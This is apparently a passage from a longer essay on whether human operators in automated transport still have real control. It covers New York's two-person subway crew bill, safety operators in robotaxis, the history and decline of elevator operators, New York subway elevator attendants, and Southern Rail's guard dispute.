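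The campaign for the bill came largely from organized labour. The Transport Workers Union strongly supported it, according to Progressive Railroading's *Hochul vetoes two-person crew mandate for NYC subway trains* (2025), while business, budget and planning groups opposed it. Opponents could cite New York University research that found 94% of the lines studied worldwide ran with one operator or none (the Marron Institute's *Research on subway operators influences New York governor* describes its effect on the debate). One-person operation is therefore normal elsewhere, but the figure doesn't show what a second person adds on a crowded New York platform.

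Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul will veto controversial bill mandating two operators on most subway trains* (2025) quotes an advocacy group, the Effective Transit Alliance, which likened the bill to requiring an operator in every elevator, a job that unions had also once fought to keep. The comparison is unfair to conductors who work the doors, but it is fairer on the lines that already run with one person, where the bill would have added a second worker.

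Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in December 2025. She said it would cost as much as $10 million a year and limit the benefit of new trains and signals, according to My Hometown Today's *Hochul rejects union-backed $10M bill requiring two-person subway crews*. The transit authority's contract with the union already requires two-person crews on most trains, so the veto did not remove conductors from them. The law would mainly have stopped the two sides from bargaining the job away. Union strength is the plain explanation for this job, and the three theories of empty posts don't cover it because the conductor has real power.

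### A human in the driverless car

Lawmakers have also tried to require human operators in driverless vehicles. California's legislature passed bills requiring them in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bills in 2023 and 2024. Boston city councillors held a hearing in July 2025 about Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service. The next day, Councillor Erin Murphy announced a proposal to require that a "human safety operator is physically present" in every autonomous vehicle, according to Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*.

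The proposed ordinance went beyond the presence requirement those words describe. The operator would have to be inside the vehicle "and able to intervene", Insurance Journal (2025) reported that October, when the proposal was still in committee. The city would also have to study the effect on ride-share drivers' jobs before it allowed any driverless cars. Reason magazine (2025) reported that an advisory committee, with seats for four labour organizations, would then recommend whether to let the cars operate.

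At a rally outside city hall, the Teamsters (2025), who represent many professional drivers, called driverless vehicles a threat to public safety, communities and livelihoods. A Boston official raised a separate doubt at the July hearing, saying Waymo had not shown it could handle the city's complex streets (GBH, *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council*, 2025). A Waymo spokesman replied in a post that the council was proposing a ban "based entirely on vibes" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2025).

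The unions' claim to speak for the public has some support. In YouGov's 2026 poll, most respondents were worried about drivers' jobs, and most were unwilling to ride in a driverless car. But they were not voting on an ordinance, and Waymo was already selling driverless rides in five other American cities by October 2025.

Understanding AI calls Murphy's proposal effectively a ban, which seems right. A robotaxi company saves money by not paying a driver, so a rule that puts a paid operator in each car takes away much of the reason to run one. Lawmakers and unions who would be happy to see no robotaxis at all therefore have a reason to demand a well-equipped operator, because the added expense discourages companies from running them. The operator might not prevent crashes, though. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a driver who was able to brake.

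Companies sometimes put a person in the car when the law doesn't require it. When Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, Texas law did not require anyone on board, but an employee called a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat. The monitor could make the car stop or pull over but had no steering wheel or pedals, which is roughly Ben's position on the imaginary train. In the San Francisco area, Tesla had no permit for driverless service and its licence from the regulator required a driver, so its employee sat in the driver's seat with the full set of controls.

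The monitor also served Tesla's interests by catching some errors and letting nervous customers see a person in the car. Tesla could eliminate the job as easily as it had created it, and in January 2026 it began offering some Austin rides with no employee in the car.

Tesla's monitors show why Boston's phrase "able to intervene" may not be enough. A council thinking of Waymo's old test drivers would expect someone who could steer, but a company could argue that a passenger with a stop button is able to intervene too. If several companies adopted that arrangement, officials might come to accept it as normal, which is the kind of drift Lauren Edelman's theory predicts. The council could prevent this by specifying the seat, the controls and the training, though a driver with all of those would still need to pay attention.

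By the summer of 2026, the argument in Portland, Oregon, had moved on to other kinds of rules. *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (Pickar, 2026) reports that a council committee was debating whether the city wanted autonomous vehicles at all, and that its ideas included a cap on fleet size. Waymo was already driving cars there with a safety driver aboard, but only to map the city before a launch.

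## How elevator operators lost first their control and then their jobs

Critics of New York's subway bill cited elevator operators as a warning, saying unions had fought to keep them after elevators could run without them. But early operators had far more control over their elevators than Ben, with his single stop button, has over his train. They set the car's speed, stopped it level with the floor, decided which calls to answer and worked the doors. Engineers automated these tasks one at a time, and operators stayed in the cars for decades with less and less to do.

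Henn's National Public Radio report, *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, gives the popular explanation for why automatic elevators took so long to catch on. They existed by 1900, but people hated them and accepted them only after a 1945 strike paralysed New York and the elevator industry set out to calm passengers. On this account, operators were kept on for half a century mainly to reassure the public. Fear did play a part, but probably a much smaller one than this explanation suggests.

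### Driving by hand

The operator of an early electric elevator worked a lever called the car switch. To stop, he had to return it to neutral at the right distance from the landing, and if he misjudged, his passengers had to step up or down. *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray in the trade magazine *Elevator World*, quotes a patent from the manufacturer Otis that gives the order in which engineers automated the driving. They first automated the car's acceleration and deceleration. Levelling, which brought the car exactly to the floor, followed in the early 1920s. After that, the operator no longer had to judge when to begin stopping.

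A 1927 newspaper report from New York, preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, describes a car at this stage. The operator registered a floor on his control board. When the car neared that floor, a light flashed, and he then put his lever out of action and let the car stop itself.

Even when operators had full manual control, they were not a reliable safeguard. Gray told Henn that hurrying businessmen used to jump into departing elevators. If one tripped and landed half inside, the operator could see the danger and controlled the car, but had no time to stop it.

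Operators also used their judgement about whom to pick up. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* quotes the engineer Charles Lerch, who wrote that an operator could obey or ignore the call signals, subject to supervision by the "starter" in charge of the cars. With a full car, he could go straight to the main floor. Operators in some buildings had less freedom. *Woolworth Building Elevators* describes a dispatcher on the main floor balcony who followed every car on a board of lamps, while the operators received a signal when to stop.

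### Push buttons for houses, operators for offices

The first push-button elevators were for people who had no operator. An 1886 design by the Boston engineer John Clark required the rider to hold a button down for the whole trip. In 1891 Andrew Coyle designed a car that went to the chosen floor after a single press. But a passenger's weight on the car's floor disabled the landing buttons, so it served one person or party at a time, as Gray explains in an early article in the Elevator World series.

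By 1902 Otis was advertising a push-button elevator for private houses. Its brochure described the controls as "so simple a child can operate the car" and showed a girl on tiptoe pressing a button. A stop button let riders halt the car anywhere and choose a new destination. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for science and engineering, gave the inventors a medal. According to Gray's article in Elevator World, the institute's committee thought elevators in busy public buildings were simpler to design because a great deal "can be left to the discretion of the operator". A car for unskilled riders had to handle any combination of button presses and door movements.

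That machine would have worked poorly in an office building because it answered one call at a time and could stop level with the floor only at fairly low speeds. Riders also had to open and close the doors by hand each time they got in or out.

In 1925 three Otis engineers, David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, applied for patents on a system that could collect several passengers on one trip. They designed two versions with an operator and one without. In the first, the operator pressed floor buttons for the passengers, worked the doors and started the car. The car then automatically stopped at the chosen floors and wherever someone had called it, and reversed at the top and bottom of the shaft. The second, for department stores, stopped at every floor, so the operator only had to start the car, work the doors and announce the merchandise.

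The operator in the first version did little on an ordinary trip, but he still had a good deal of power through the control box. The table compares that box with the passengers' panel in the third version.

| Control | What it let the operator do | Did passengers have it in the third version? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting lever | Open the doors, close them and send the car off | No |
| Safety switch | Cut the power and brake the car in an emergency | Yes |
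| Handwheel | Reverse the car partway through a run | Yes, as a direction switch |
| Non-stop switch | Pass waiting passengers when the car was full | No |
| Slow-speed switch | Run at half speed to adjust the gap between cars | No |
| Emergency switch, behind glass | Run with the doors open, for example in a fire | No |
| Auxiliary motor switch | Use the small levelling motor if the main one failed | No |
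| Light switch | Light the car | No |

Elevator World also mentions a panel that showed the operator which calls were waiting. Gray considers it redundant because the car answered the calls anyway. He takes all the switches together as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove operators from large, busy buildings.

This operator still had real control. As with Cora's departure button, the car stayed where it was until he moved the starting lever. He stood a few feet from the doorway when he moved it, so he could see whether anyone was in the way. The safety switch did the same job as Ben's emergency stop. But he had lost the routine driving, and with it most of the practice that had made him skilled.

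Otis soon advertised this loss of skill as a benefit. Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* quotes a 1926 advertisement that called push-button control "safer and surer than human hands and heads". In an undated advertisement from Hong Kong, Otis promised service "independent of the attendant's ability or alertness". But in the same advertisement, it told owners of busy buildings they needed full-time attendants to prevent overcrowding and get people on and off promptly, which required authority over passengers but very little control over the elevator.

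Operating the doors was the hardest task to automate. In the operator's version of the late 1920s, the doors began to open by themselves when the car was a few inches from the landing. The operator closed them with a lever, and the car then left automatically. The version that passengers operated themselves had no power doors, although manufacturers already sold them. Gray suggests that power doors may have seemed too crude to be safe without an operator. Otis' *Electronic Doors* (1960) advertised doors that sensed a passenger and reversed before touching anyone, a feature the company had first announced in 1950.

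Some owners bought "dual control" elevators. An operator drove the car during the morning, noon and evening rushes, and passengers pressed the buttons themselves for the rest of the day, so one part-time employee was enough. These owners evidently wanted an operator to handle the crowds, since tenants who were too frightened to ride alone would have needed one all day.

### The strike that stopped Manhattan

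By 1945 individual operators had been losing control over their cars for a generation, but together they could still bring a city to a halt. That May, members of Local 32-B, the New York building workers' union, voted 6,780 to 199 to strike. Office-building staff worked 46 hours a week at the ordinary hourly rate and wanted a 40-hour week, according to Keller (1945) in *Trade Union Notes*, a column in a socialist weekly. Mayor Fiorello La Guardia threatened to have the city's health commissioner keep the elevators running.

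The strike began on September 24, three weeks after the end of the war. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Work Stoppages Caused by Labor-Management Disputes in 1945* (1946) lists 15,000 strikers and a duration of about six days, and attributes the strike to a War Labor Board decision on wages and hours. *Liftmen Strike* (1945), a cable from the first day printed in the Timaru Herald, reported 11,000 strikers in 975 office buildings and effects in at least 1,575. The lower figure may be an early count. Office workers climbed the stairs of the Empire State Building, where 72 elevators normally ran.

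The next day's cable, the Timaru Herald's *Commercial Life Paralysed* (1945), reported that 250,000 clothing workers were idle and called the garment district a ghost town. Some workers refused to climb dozens of flights of stairs, others to cross a picket line. Freeman (2021), in *Working Class New York*, says the strike kept over a million and a half people from work and that the garment unions followed an "unwritten law" to respect pickets. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on the strike, also attributes much of the strikers' power to this solidarity.

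The pickets also made it hard to replace the operators. When the owners of one insurance building tried, a twenty-year-old striker named Evelyn Wensel slapped and punched her replacement and became the first person arrested. Freeman says the strikers' militancy made it impractical to use strikebreakers on a large scale. The skill the job required seems to have been less of an obstacle, at least in cars that levelled and stopped by themselves.

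Governor Thomas Dewey got both sides to accept an arbitrator, who ruled largely in the strikers' favour. According to the union's history, 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*, the strike also ended with a ten-year peace agreement and an anti-discrimination policy.

Henn's claim that the strike cost New York "a hundred million dollars in lost taxes" is doubtful. In Freeman's account, $100 million is the estimated loss to the whole economy. Federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day, which would total $48 million over six days. Some of that tax was probably delayed rather than lost, since the strike also stopped the mail and kept tax collectors from their offices.

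Even the $100 million figure is uncertain. On the fifth day, La Guardia said only that the strike had cost employers and workers "millions of dollars", according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945). The Bureau of Labor Statistics declined to estimate the total effect of that year's strikes on the economy because nobody could measure the secondary effects.

Henn also claims that the strike turned building owners towards automatic elevators, but he quotes no owner from the time. Newspaper cables from that week describe stairs, pickets and arbitration and don't mention automatic cars, though they are so short that this means little. Otis did receive record orders in 1946, 42% above its previous record year of 1929. The company's history attributes them to demand for new elevators and for modernizing old ones that had built up during years of depression and war.

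Operators had also shown their power before 1945. They struck across the city in 1936, when some tenants sided with them and others organized against them (Elevator World's *A Tin Hat at the Elevator Historical Society*). In 1943 a strike at Radio City affected buildings where 27,000 people worked (Dominion's *Skyscraper Liftmen on Strike* (1943)). Two years after the 1945 strike, 500 operators and other building staff walked out in midtown, and all but seven owners signed union agreements the same day, which shows that those owners still depended on their operators (Pessimists Archive's *Thousands Climb In Elevator Strike* (1947)).

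Strikes must have made automatic elevators more attractive, but New York's 1945 strike was probably not the turning point. If it had been, the city's landlords should have been the first to act, but the earliest automatic systems for busy offices went up in other cities.

### Automatic cars with operators in them

According to Otis, the first of these systems, which it called Autotronic, opened in 1950 in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. A few months later an office building in New Orleans opened with four such elevators. Southeastern Architectural Archive's *NEW* (2011) describes how, when one car left the first floor, another started down from the top to replace it. The building's owners hoped to save on staff.

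This system, called group control, automated the starter's job as well as the operator's. In the morning rush it sent the cars on as many upward trips as possible, and at quitting time it favoured downward ones. Time's *Goods & Services*, on an installation in Evanston, Illinois, reports Otis's claim that the system made self-service practical in busy office buildings "for the first time". Otis was selling the system, but its claim fits poorly with the popular story, because it implies that the company's earlier automatic elevators had not been good enough for such buildings.

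Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, argued in a May 1950 patent application that cars without operators were "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic. He proposed moving the operator to a console on the first floor, with a television camera and a two-way speaker in every car. The operator would ask passengers where they were going, press the button for them and send the car off. When a Philadelphia reporter asked operators about automatic elevators in 1952, they expected to keep their jobs for "many, many years" (Elevator World).

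Some operators stayed on in cars that could run without them because the public, *The New Yorker* wrote in 1954, "remains leery" of self-service. Most elevators going into big new buildings were automatic, but owners would employ operators to run them until tenants became "brave enough to do their own button pushing", according to the same passage, which Gray quotes in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*.

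If the magazine was right, this is the clearest case of a job kept for reassurance, because the owner had already paid for an elevator that could run without an operator. The operator in such a car could still hold the door or press the stop button, but so could any passenger. The only power he still had that they lacked was whatever authority his uniform gave him over them.

But the evidence is one humorous magazine article, and landlords may have had other reasons for keeping their staff. In New York, for example, they had to deal with a union that had closed the business district only nine years earlier.

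### What replaced the operator

The same *New Yorker* article was about a talking elevator that Westinghouse, Otis's rival, had installed in the new National Distillers Building in New York. Westinghouse called the system Phantom Voice. A passenger who got in and did nothing heard "Press your floor button, please!" One who held the door heard a request to release it. The magazine's writer pressed the red emergency button to see what would happen. The car stopped, and a recording explained why and told him to pull the button out if the emergency had passed.

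Otis followed in 1955 with Elevoice, which played its messages from a magnetic drum in the machinery room. Both companies sold the voice as an aid for passengers used to having an operator. Many of the messages were practical and got people to choose a floor and stand clear of the doors. Others mostly offered comfort, such as "Be calm; a protective device is now in operation." *The New Yorker* said it preferred a talking elevator to a talking operator, since the elevator didn't tell jokes or sell sweepstakes tickets, but it expected owners to silence the voices as soon as passengers had got used to riding alone.

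The recording could do nothing in an emergency, so passengers needed a way to act, and the stop button gave them one of the operator's most important powers. A passenger who sees an arm caught in a door is as close to it as an operator would have been and can press the button just as fast. She probably knows less than an operator did about what to do next, so manufacturers connected passengers to someone who knew more. One version of the Westinghouse message told passengers they could talk to an engineer through the speaker in the car, and Gray recalls another recording that directed them to a telephone.

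Henn treats the stop button and the pictures of children pressing buttons as part of a campaign that followed the strike, but both had already appeared in Otis's 1902 brochure. If they were enough to calm people, they probably would not have taken fifty years to work.

Buttons and recordings did not protect passengers from one another. In 1953 a union of Chicago elevator operators made this danger the centre of a campaign against automatic cars, as a newspaper clipping shows (Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators* (1953)). Martin Dwyer, who led the local of 4,000 operators and starters, told tenants that their rent would not go down and that operators could have prevented robberies, assaults and even murders in apartment buildings. He added that operators had certain police powers and carried badges to prove it.

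Dwyer had an obvious interest, and the clipping includes no crime figures, but he was right that an operator did more than run the elevator. An operator with a badge had some authority over a threatening passenger, which a better control system could not provide. His argument also reached tenants who trusted the machinery.

Ten years later, some riders in New York had the fear Dwyer described. Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), which retells a news report from that November, mentions young women who refused to board an empty car and waited until perhaps half a dozen people were inside. The police had no figures showing that crime had risen since automatic elevators became common. Passengers on Finland's driverless buses had a similar worry half a century later.

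Some newer buildings put television cameras in the cars and screens in the lobby for the doorman. One doorman on East 61st Street saw a man he didn't recognize, went after him and threw him out. The doorman there could still watch over the passengers and act on what he saw, though he might arrive too late to stop an attack. Having one employee cover both the elevators and the front door must also have been much cheaper than having an operator in each car.

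### How the jobs disappeared

New York had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, a fall of 71%, according to the union president Thomas Shortman. He expected the job to be "a thing of the past" in the city within another decade. These are union figures, not an official count, but Shortman had no obvious reason to exaggerate his own side's losses.

In 1963, the Empire State Building employed 100 operators for its 74 elevators. The management planned to have 58 automatic elevators running by the end of 1965, at a cost of $2 million, and to dismiss 65 operators. It expected to recover the money within five years (Realtime 1960s).

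The plan works out at about $34,500 per elevator. If the savings came only from the operators, each of them must have been costing the building at least

$2,000,000 ÷ (65 × 5) ≈ $6,150 a year.

In 1927 an Otis representative had told building owners that an apartment house with two elevators running day and night needed four operators, at about $4,000 a year, or $1,000 each (Gray). The later figure isn't strictly comparable, and prices had risen in the meantime, but labour costs had evidently become a much stronger reason to automate.

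Automatic elevators were much easier to justify in a new building. Time reports that the Evanston system cost only 2½% more to install than ordinary cars with operators, so a developer who was already buying elevators could avoid years of wages for a small extra payment. The owner of an old skyscraper had to replace equipment that still worked, which helps explain why the Empire State Building began converting its elevators more than a decade after Dallas.

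The economist James Bessen compared the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census with those that remained some sixty years later. Only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation (World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated*). By his count, falling demand had ended another 32 occupations and obsolete technology five more (Fox News' *Machines Have Only Completely Stolen One US Occupation Since 1950*). Most machines take over only part of a job. The part left to elevator operators was mainly courtesy, crowd control and security, and few landlords would pay a full wage for those.

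A few elevator operators remain, though the census no longer has a category for them. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes a man in Minneapolis who still runs a 1926 Otis car by hand, and New York's subway kept attendants in some of its deepest stations.

### Rules that lapsed with the task

The law did less to preserve operators than it had for locomotive firemen. A local building code from New York State, published by eCode360, requires a "competent operator of reliable and industrious habits" to be in charge of every passenger elevator "except full automatic push-button elevators". The operator must be at least 18 and have experience under a competent instructor. If the superintendent of buildings finds him unqualified, the owner must take him off the elevator at once.

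This was more than a presence requirement, since putting just anyone in a uniform would not have satisfied it. But it was not a full authority requirement, because it didn't mention working hours or protection for an operator who refused to run an unsafe car. It also depended on the type of elevator, so an owner who installed a fully automatic one no longer needed an operator, and the requirement did not have to be repealed. The Arkansas full-crew law for railways did not lapse in this way.

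Under the same code, officials still had to inspect every passenger elevator, including automatic ones, at least once every three months and test its safety devices at least once a year. The owner had to report every accident. So the code removed the operator from the car but kept other people responsible for checking the machine, with the power to shut it down.

*An act relating to licenses for elevator operators*, passed in Minnesota in 1951, instead kept a rule that nobody could operate a passenger elevator in the state's largest cities without a licence. A building inspector had to test whether each applicant knew how elevators are built and could run one. The licensing section has no exception for automatic cars. Read literally, it would have required a licence from every tenant who pressed a button, though it seems unlikely that inspectors enforced it that way.

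### Did fear cause a fifty-year delay?

Some passengers were afraid. Gray told Henn that people walked into an automatic elevator, looked around, and walked back out to ask where the operator was. *The New Yorker* reported in 1954 that the public was still wary. But fear doesn't explain the whole delay, because in 1900 owners had no automatic elevator suitable for a busy office building.

The technology for automatic elevators arrived gradually. Accurate stopping at high speed came in the early 1920s, collective control in 1925, and group control and doors that reversed without touching anyone in about 1950. In houses and small apartment buildings, where simpler machines were adequate, people had long been pressing their own buttons by then. A 1926 article in an architects' magazine recommended the automatic elevator to tenants because it "never loafs in the hallways" and never forgets to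 stop.

The Depression and the war also delayed the replacement of operators, because owners had few occasions to buy new elevators. New Orleans had built hardly any commercial office buildings for two decades when its first automatic elevators opened in 1950 (Southeastern Architectural Archive). Other cities may have had different building cycles, but the surge in orders at Otis in 1946 suggests that many owners had been putting off purchases.

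The explanations from fear and from engineering partly overlap. A passenger in 1926 had good reason to distrust a heavy power door with no operator to watch it, and Gray suspects that the engineers shared the concern. Better doors would have reduced both the danger and the fear of it, so the apparent change in passengers' attitudes in the 1950s was probably in part a reasonable response to safer doors.

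In busy offices, then, fear could explain a delay only from around 1950. Four years later, some owners were still paying operators to press buttons in automatic cars, and by 1963 New York had lost more than two-thirds of its operators. Even if nervous tenants caused all thirteen years of delay, which is unlikely given the cost of converting old buildings, that would be about a quarter of the time in the popular story.

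## Attendants who stayed after their control work had gone

Automatic elevators had ended most operators' jobs in New York by the mid-1960s, but the city's subway still had attendants in a few of its elevators in 2023, although their employer had tried several times to move them to other work. In England, the train company Southern began taking door control away from its guards in 2016 and making them "on-board supervisors". Both groups stayed on board after they had stopped controlling the machines, and had to explain why they were still needed there.

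### A night shift at 191st Street

The New York attendants worked at five deep stations in Washington Heights, in Upper Manhattan: two at 181st Street and one each at 168th, 190th and 191st. The deepest is 180 feet below the street. Until January 2004, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, opened an elevator at these stations only when it had an operator for it. It then cut 22 jobs and kept one elevator per station staffed around the clock. Sangha reported in *Operators not standing by* that passengers rode the others by themselves on the first day. The machinery is very unlikely to have changed overnight, so elevators without operators had probably stayed shut because of the MTA's own rule.

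*I Spent An Overnight Shift With One Of The Few Remaining Subway Elevator Attendants* (Gothamist, 2019) describes James Ramsay's 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. shift with Lisa Clark, who rode the elevator at 191st Street with jazz playing on her phone. She left her seat once, to use the bathroom. By Ramsay's count they made about 750 trips of 35 seconds each, which must be too many because it leaves less than four seconds per stop for the doors to open and people to walk in. After about 1 a.m. the elevator would run empty for 15 or 20 minutes at a time.

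Ramsay doesn't mention Clark doing anything to the elevator that a passenger couldn't have done. Clark wasn't a guard either. Attendants carry no weapons and stay out of fights, and Clark said she wasn't even allowed to carry mace. She was like Ada on the imaginary metro line, who has no controls, except that Clark could phone for help.

All the attendants were officially station cleaners on restricted duty because a medical condition kept them from their normal work. Clark had arthritis. Mr. Beller's Neighborhood (2004), a website of New York stories, describes a man who had worked in the 181st Street elevator since 1993, after hurting his knee. Damon Shelley, a union officer, told Gothamist that the subway had no other job without physical strain. An injured cleaner who could sit in an elevator kept working instead of going on disability leave, which paid 60% of wages after 26 weeks.

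So the job was useful to the staff whether or not it helped passengers. This is the "warm body" role on Crootof and colleagues' list, though with a better justification than keeping somebody employed.

### What riders got out of it

Riders told NY1, a local news channel, that they felt safer with an attendant when they came home late, and one felt "welcomed home". Josephine DeJesus, a union representative, said many riders let two other elevators go by to wait for the one with an operator, though she gave no figures. If she was right, that is better evidence than an answer to a poll, because waiting underground at midnight is inconvenient.

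In an emergency, attendants could call for help. One told Gothamist that he had called 911 for an older man who collapsed from a diabetic attack, and around the time of the 2004 cuts an operator at 181st Street helped save a passenger who had been stabbed. Shelley described an elevator that stuck halfway with an attendant and a claustrophobic young woman inside. The attendant could do nothing about the elevator and also needed rescuing, but calmed the woman, possibly preventing a panic attack, until firefighters took them both out through a hatch.

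The MTA pointed out in 2018 that every elevator had a talkback system that let passengers talk to an agent in the station booth. This provides most of the help an attendant could give, but a passenger who has collapsed can't use it. It also depends on someone being in the booth, and the MTA proposed closing some booths in the same budget. In TWU Local 100's *"Temporary Booth Closures?" We'll See You In Court*, the Brooklyn borough president, Antonio Reynoso, says that people in trouble look for a worker, not a button to press.

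When the MTA later finished replacing the elevators at 181st Street, it announced a monitoring system for faster responses, two cameras in each elevator, and batteries that would let people leave during a power cut (MTA, 2021). The batteries would probably help someone stuck in a stalled elevator more than an attendant would, but they don't protect anyone from a threatening stranger.

It isn't clear whether attendants reduced crime. According to MTA figures published by Gothamist, there were 675 assaults and 22 thefts against transit employees at the five stations between 2016 and March 2019. That is about four assaults a week, which seems a lot for five stations, and the article doesn't define assault. None of the thefts was from an attendant. The figures leave out crimes against passengers and include no comparison between staffed and unstaffed elevators. The 2004 cuts would have allowed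 a decent comparison, since most of the elevators lost their operators on a single day, but nobody seems to have published one.

Ellen Langer, a psychologist at Harvard, told Gothamist that people behave better when they feel observed, and even when they can see themselves in a mirror. If so, an attendant could prevent some crime without having any power, although a mirror could also do this at a lower cost.

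The data on breakdowns are no more helpful, because they cover the whole subway and don't separate out the elevators that had attendants. According to *MTA settles suit to make subway elevators more reliable* (Khalifeh, 2026), the MTA's chair said in July 2026 that subway elevators were working 97 to 98% of the time, and the agency agreed to keep the rate above 95%. An elevator that works 95% of the time is out of order for about 18 days a year.

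An attendant's presence may not get faults reported sooner. DNAinfo's *168th Street 1 Train Elevators Cause Nightmare Commute, Riders Say* (2015) describes a morning when, according to riders, two of the four elevators failed and people waited 20 minutes to get out. An MTA spokesman said nobody had reported a problem that day. The station should have had an attendant on duty at the time, though one morning doesn't prove much.

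### The MTA tries to cut the job

The MTA tried to remove the attendants in the 1970s, 2003, 2007, 2018 and 2023. Only the 2003 attempt led to cuts, and protests forced the agency to keep one attendant per station.

The 2018 plan would have reassigned 26 attendants. The MTA expected to save $11 million over five years, NY1 reported, or about $85,000 a year per attendant. It didn't intend to lay anyone off, so the saving presumably depended on having the attendants do other work that it would otherwise have paid for. TWU Local 100, the New York branch of the Transport Workers Union, objected in *Union: Keep Elevators Staffed* that the new duties were too hard for people with injuries, and said that operators could alert the police and stop people from panicking. Union members handed out leaflets to riders, and on October 30 the MTA dropped the plan after talks between the union's president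 and the head of the subway (TWU Local 100's *Elevator Positions are Saved* (2018)).

In June 2023 the MTA tried again, this time saying that new elevators with updated security and communications made it possible to move the operators to cleaning (Elevator World's *NYC MTA Plans To Reassign Elevator Operators at Deep Manhattan Stations*). The Chief's *Judge pauses MTA plan to remove elevator operators* put the number of jobs at 19, while TWU Local 100 counted 27.

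The union sued, along with some of the operators, Congressman Adriano Espaillat, three other elected officials and the president of a disability association. They argued that the MTA had skipped the public hearings that the state's Public Authorities Law requires. They also argued that the cuts would violate the city's Human Rights Law by making the subway harder for disabled riders to use and forcing disabled workers out of their posts (TWU Local 100). One judge halted the plan on July 14, two days before it was to take effect. On August 4 a second judge, Machelle Sweeting, barred the MTA from removing the operators without first holding public hearings.

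Elevator World's *Judge Keeps NY Elevator Operators in Place With Order* (2023) quotes Sweeting's reasoning that removing the attendant "does amount to a closing" of the means of access to the station. The elevators would have kept running, and most had run without an attendant since 2004, so this is strange if taken literally. The ruling makes more sense if access depends on whether people can actually use the elevator, because a rider who can't manage alone, or is too frightened to try, would lose access without the attendant.

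The order gave the attendants no new powers and didn't find that they prevented crime or accidents. The MTA could still remove them after a hearing. In *Rep. Adriano Espaillat Statement on the Decision Allowing Elevator Operators to Remain*, Espaillat (2023) looked forward to the hearings, and Sweeting set dates at the end of August to consider the Human Rights Law. There seem to be no reports of a public hearing, an appeal or a final ruling since then, so the attendants have probably kept their posts by default.

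*Espaillat v Foye* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2021), an earlier case that is easy to confuse with this one, concerned station booths rather than elevators. Espaillat and two others sued over a change affecting 185 station agents who covered the booths during their colleagues' lunch breaks. The MTA called the change a reallocation of staff. The judge held that locking a booth for half an hour partially closed the station, so the MTA had to hold hearings. (The ruling gives 1,110 to 1,480 such closures a week, but each of the 185 agents covered six to eight booths a day, so that appears to be the daily figure.) Two years later, Sweeting's order extended much the same idea to an elevator that still worked.

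A third judge has since ruled on access for disabled riders, again in a case about booths. In January 2026 the MTA announced that it would leave a booth locked for a full eight-hour shift if its agent was ill or on holiday. *MTA loses bid to eliminate mandatory staffing of subway token booths* (Nessen, 2026) reports that a court blocked the policy that September. The judge found that it deprived riders with mobility and visual impairments of equal access, and that the MTA had again failed to hold a hearing. Most riders now pay at the turnstile, so the agents have also lost most of their original work. The decision doesn't settle the elevator case, but a lawyer for the attendants would cite it.

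### Southern takes the doors from its guards

A guard on a British train is roughly what New Yorkers call a conductor. On Southern, which Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR) operated, guards worked the doors and took part in dispatch, the procedure for checking that a train can safely leave the platform. In February 2016 GTR started to replace them with on-board supervisors, who do neither. The driver works the doors instead, and the railway calls this driver-controlled operation. In driver-only operation, the driver also works the doors, but the train has no second member of staff.

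| Power or duty | Guard | On-board supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the doors | Yes | No, the driver does it |
| Dispatching the train | Yes, with the driver | No, the driver does it |
| Holding the train back by being absent | Yes | No, if the route is approved for driver-only operation |
| Status as safety-critical staff | Yes | No |
| Helping passengers and calling for help | Yes | Yes, when there is one on the train |

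The third row matters most for what follows. A train rostered to have a guard could not leave without one. The Office of Rail and Road, which regulates railway safety, accepts that a driver-controlled train may run with only a driver if the rostered second person isn't available, provided somebody has assessed the route for running that way.

The guards' union, the National Union of Rail, Maritime and Transport Workers (RMT), wanted a guaranteed second safety-critical person on every train, and insisted that the dispute was about more than who closed the doors. The strongest example in its *Southern Rail Dispute* is an accident near Watford in September 2016, when a train hit a landslip, derailed and collided with another train. The driver was effectively trapped in the cab, and RMT says the guard was central to getting passengers off safely. RMT also argued that without a guaranteed guard,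 disabled passengers would be worse off at unstaffed stations and in emergencies.

The RMT union's other main argument was about accidents as people get on and off trains. *Rail dispute* (2016), by the British fact-checking organization Full Fact, describes the union's dossier of ten such accidents that investigators had looked into since 2011. Eight involved driver-only trains and two involved trains with guards. RMT estimated that about 30% of services were driver-only, so if both methods were equally safe, we would expect about three of the ten accidents to involve driver-only trains.

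The difference between eight and three is large, but the comparison is too crude to settle anything. Driver-only trains are common on busy commuter lines, where more people pass through the doors at each stop, so the right comparison would be accidents per passenger boarding. Investigators also look into only some accidents.

The Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body that does safety research, concluded the opposite. It said in June 2016 that it had found no increased risk from dispatching a train without a guard in 15 years of projects, "providing the correct procedures have been followed". It suggested this might even be safer, because a driver who works alone can't misunderstand a guard. The regulator inspected Southern's routes and reported in January 2017 that the new method met the legal requirements, given suitable equipment, procedures and competent staff. It also listed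 improvements Southern needed to make.

RMT replied that neither body was independent. Train companies had seats on the Board, and the regulator depended on industry fees and on a government that wanted the change. RMT also accused the Board of recommending cameras on trains in 2015 because they were cheapest, although its own risk analysis favoured cameras on platforms.

Even if both bodies were entirely independent, their findings would not answer the union's best argument, because they concern only how a train leaves a platform. They do not cover who would lead passengers out of a tunnel if the driver were trapped in the cab. RMT made this complaint, saying that the regulator had confined itself to door control. The Board's conclusion also assumes that staff follow the procedures, while the dossier counts what happened when staff used the equipment in practice, so both could be right.

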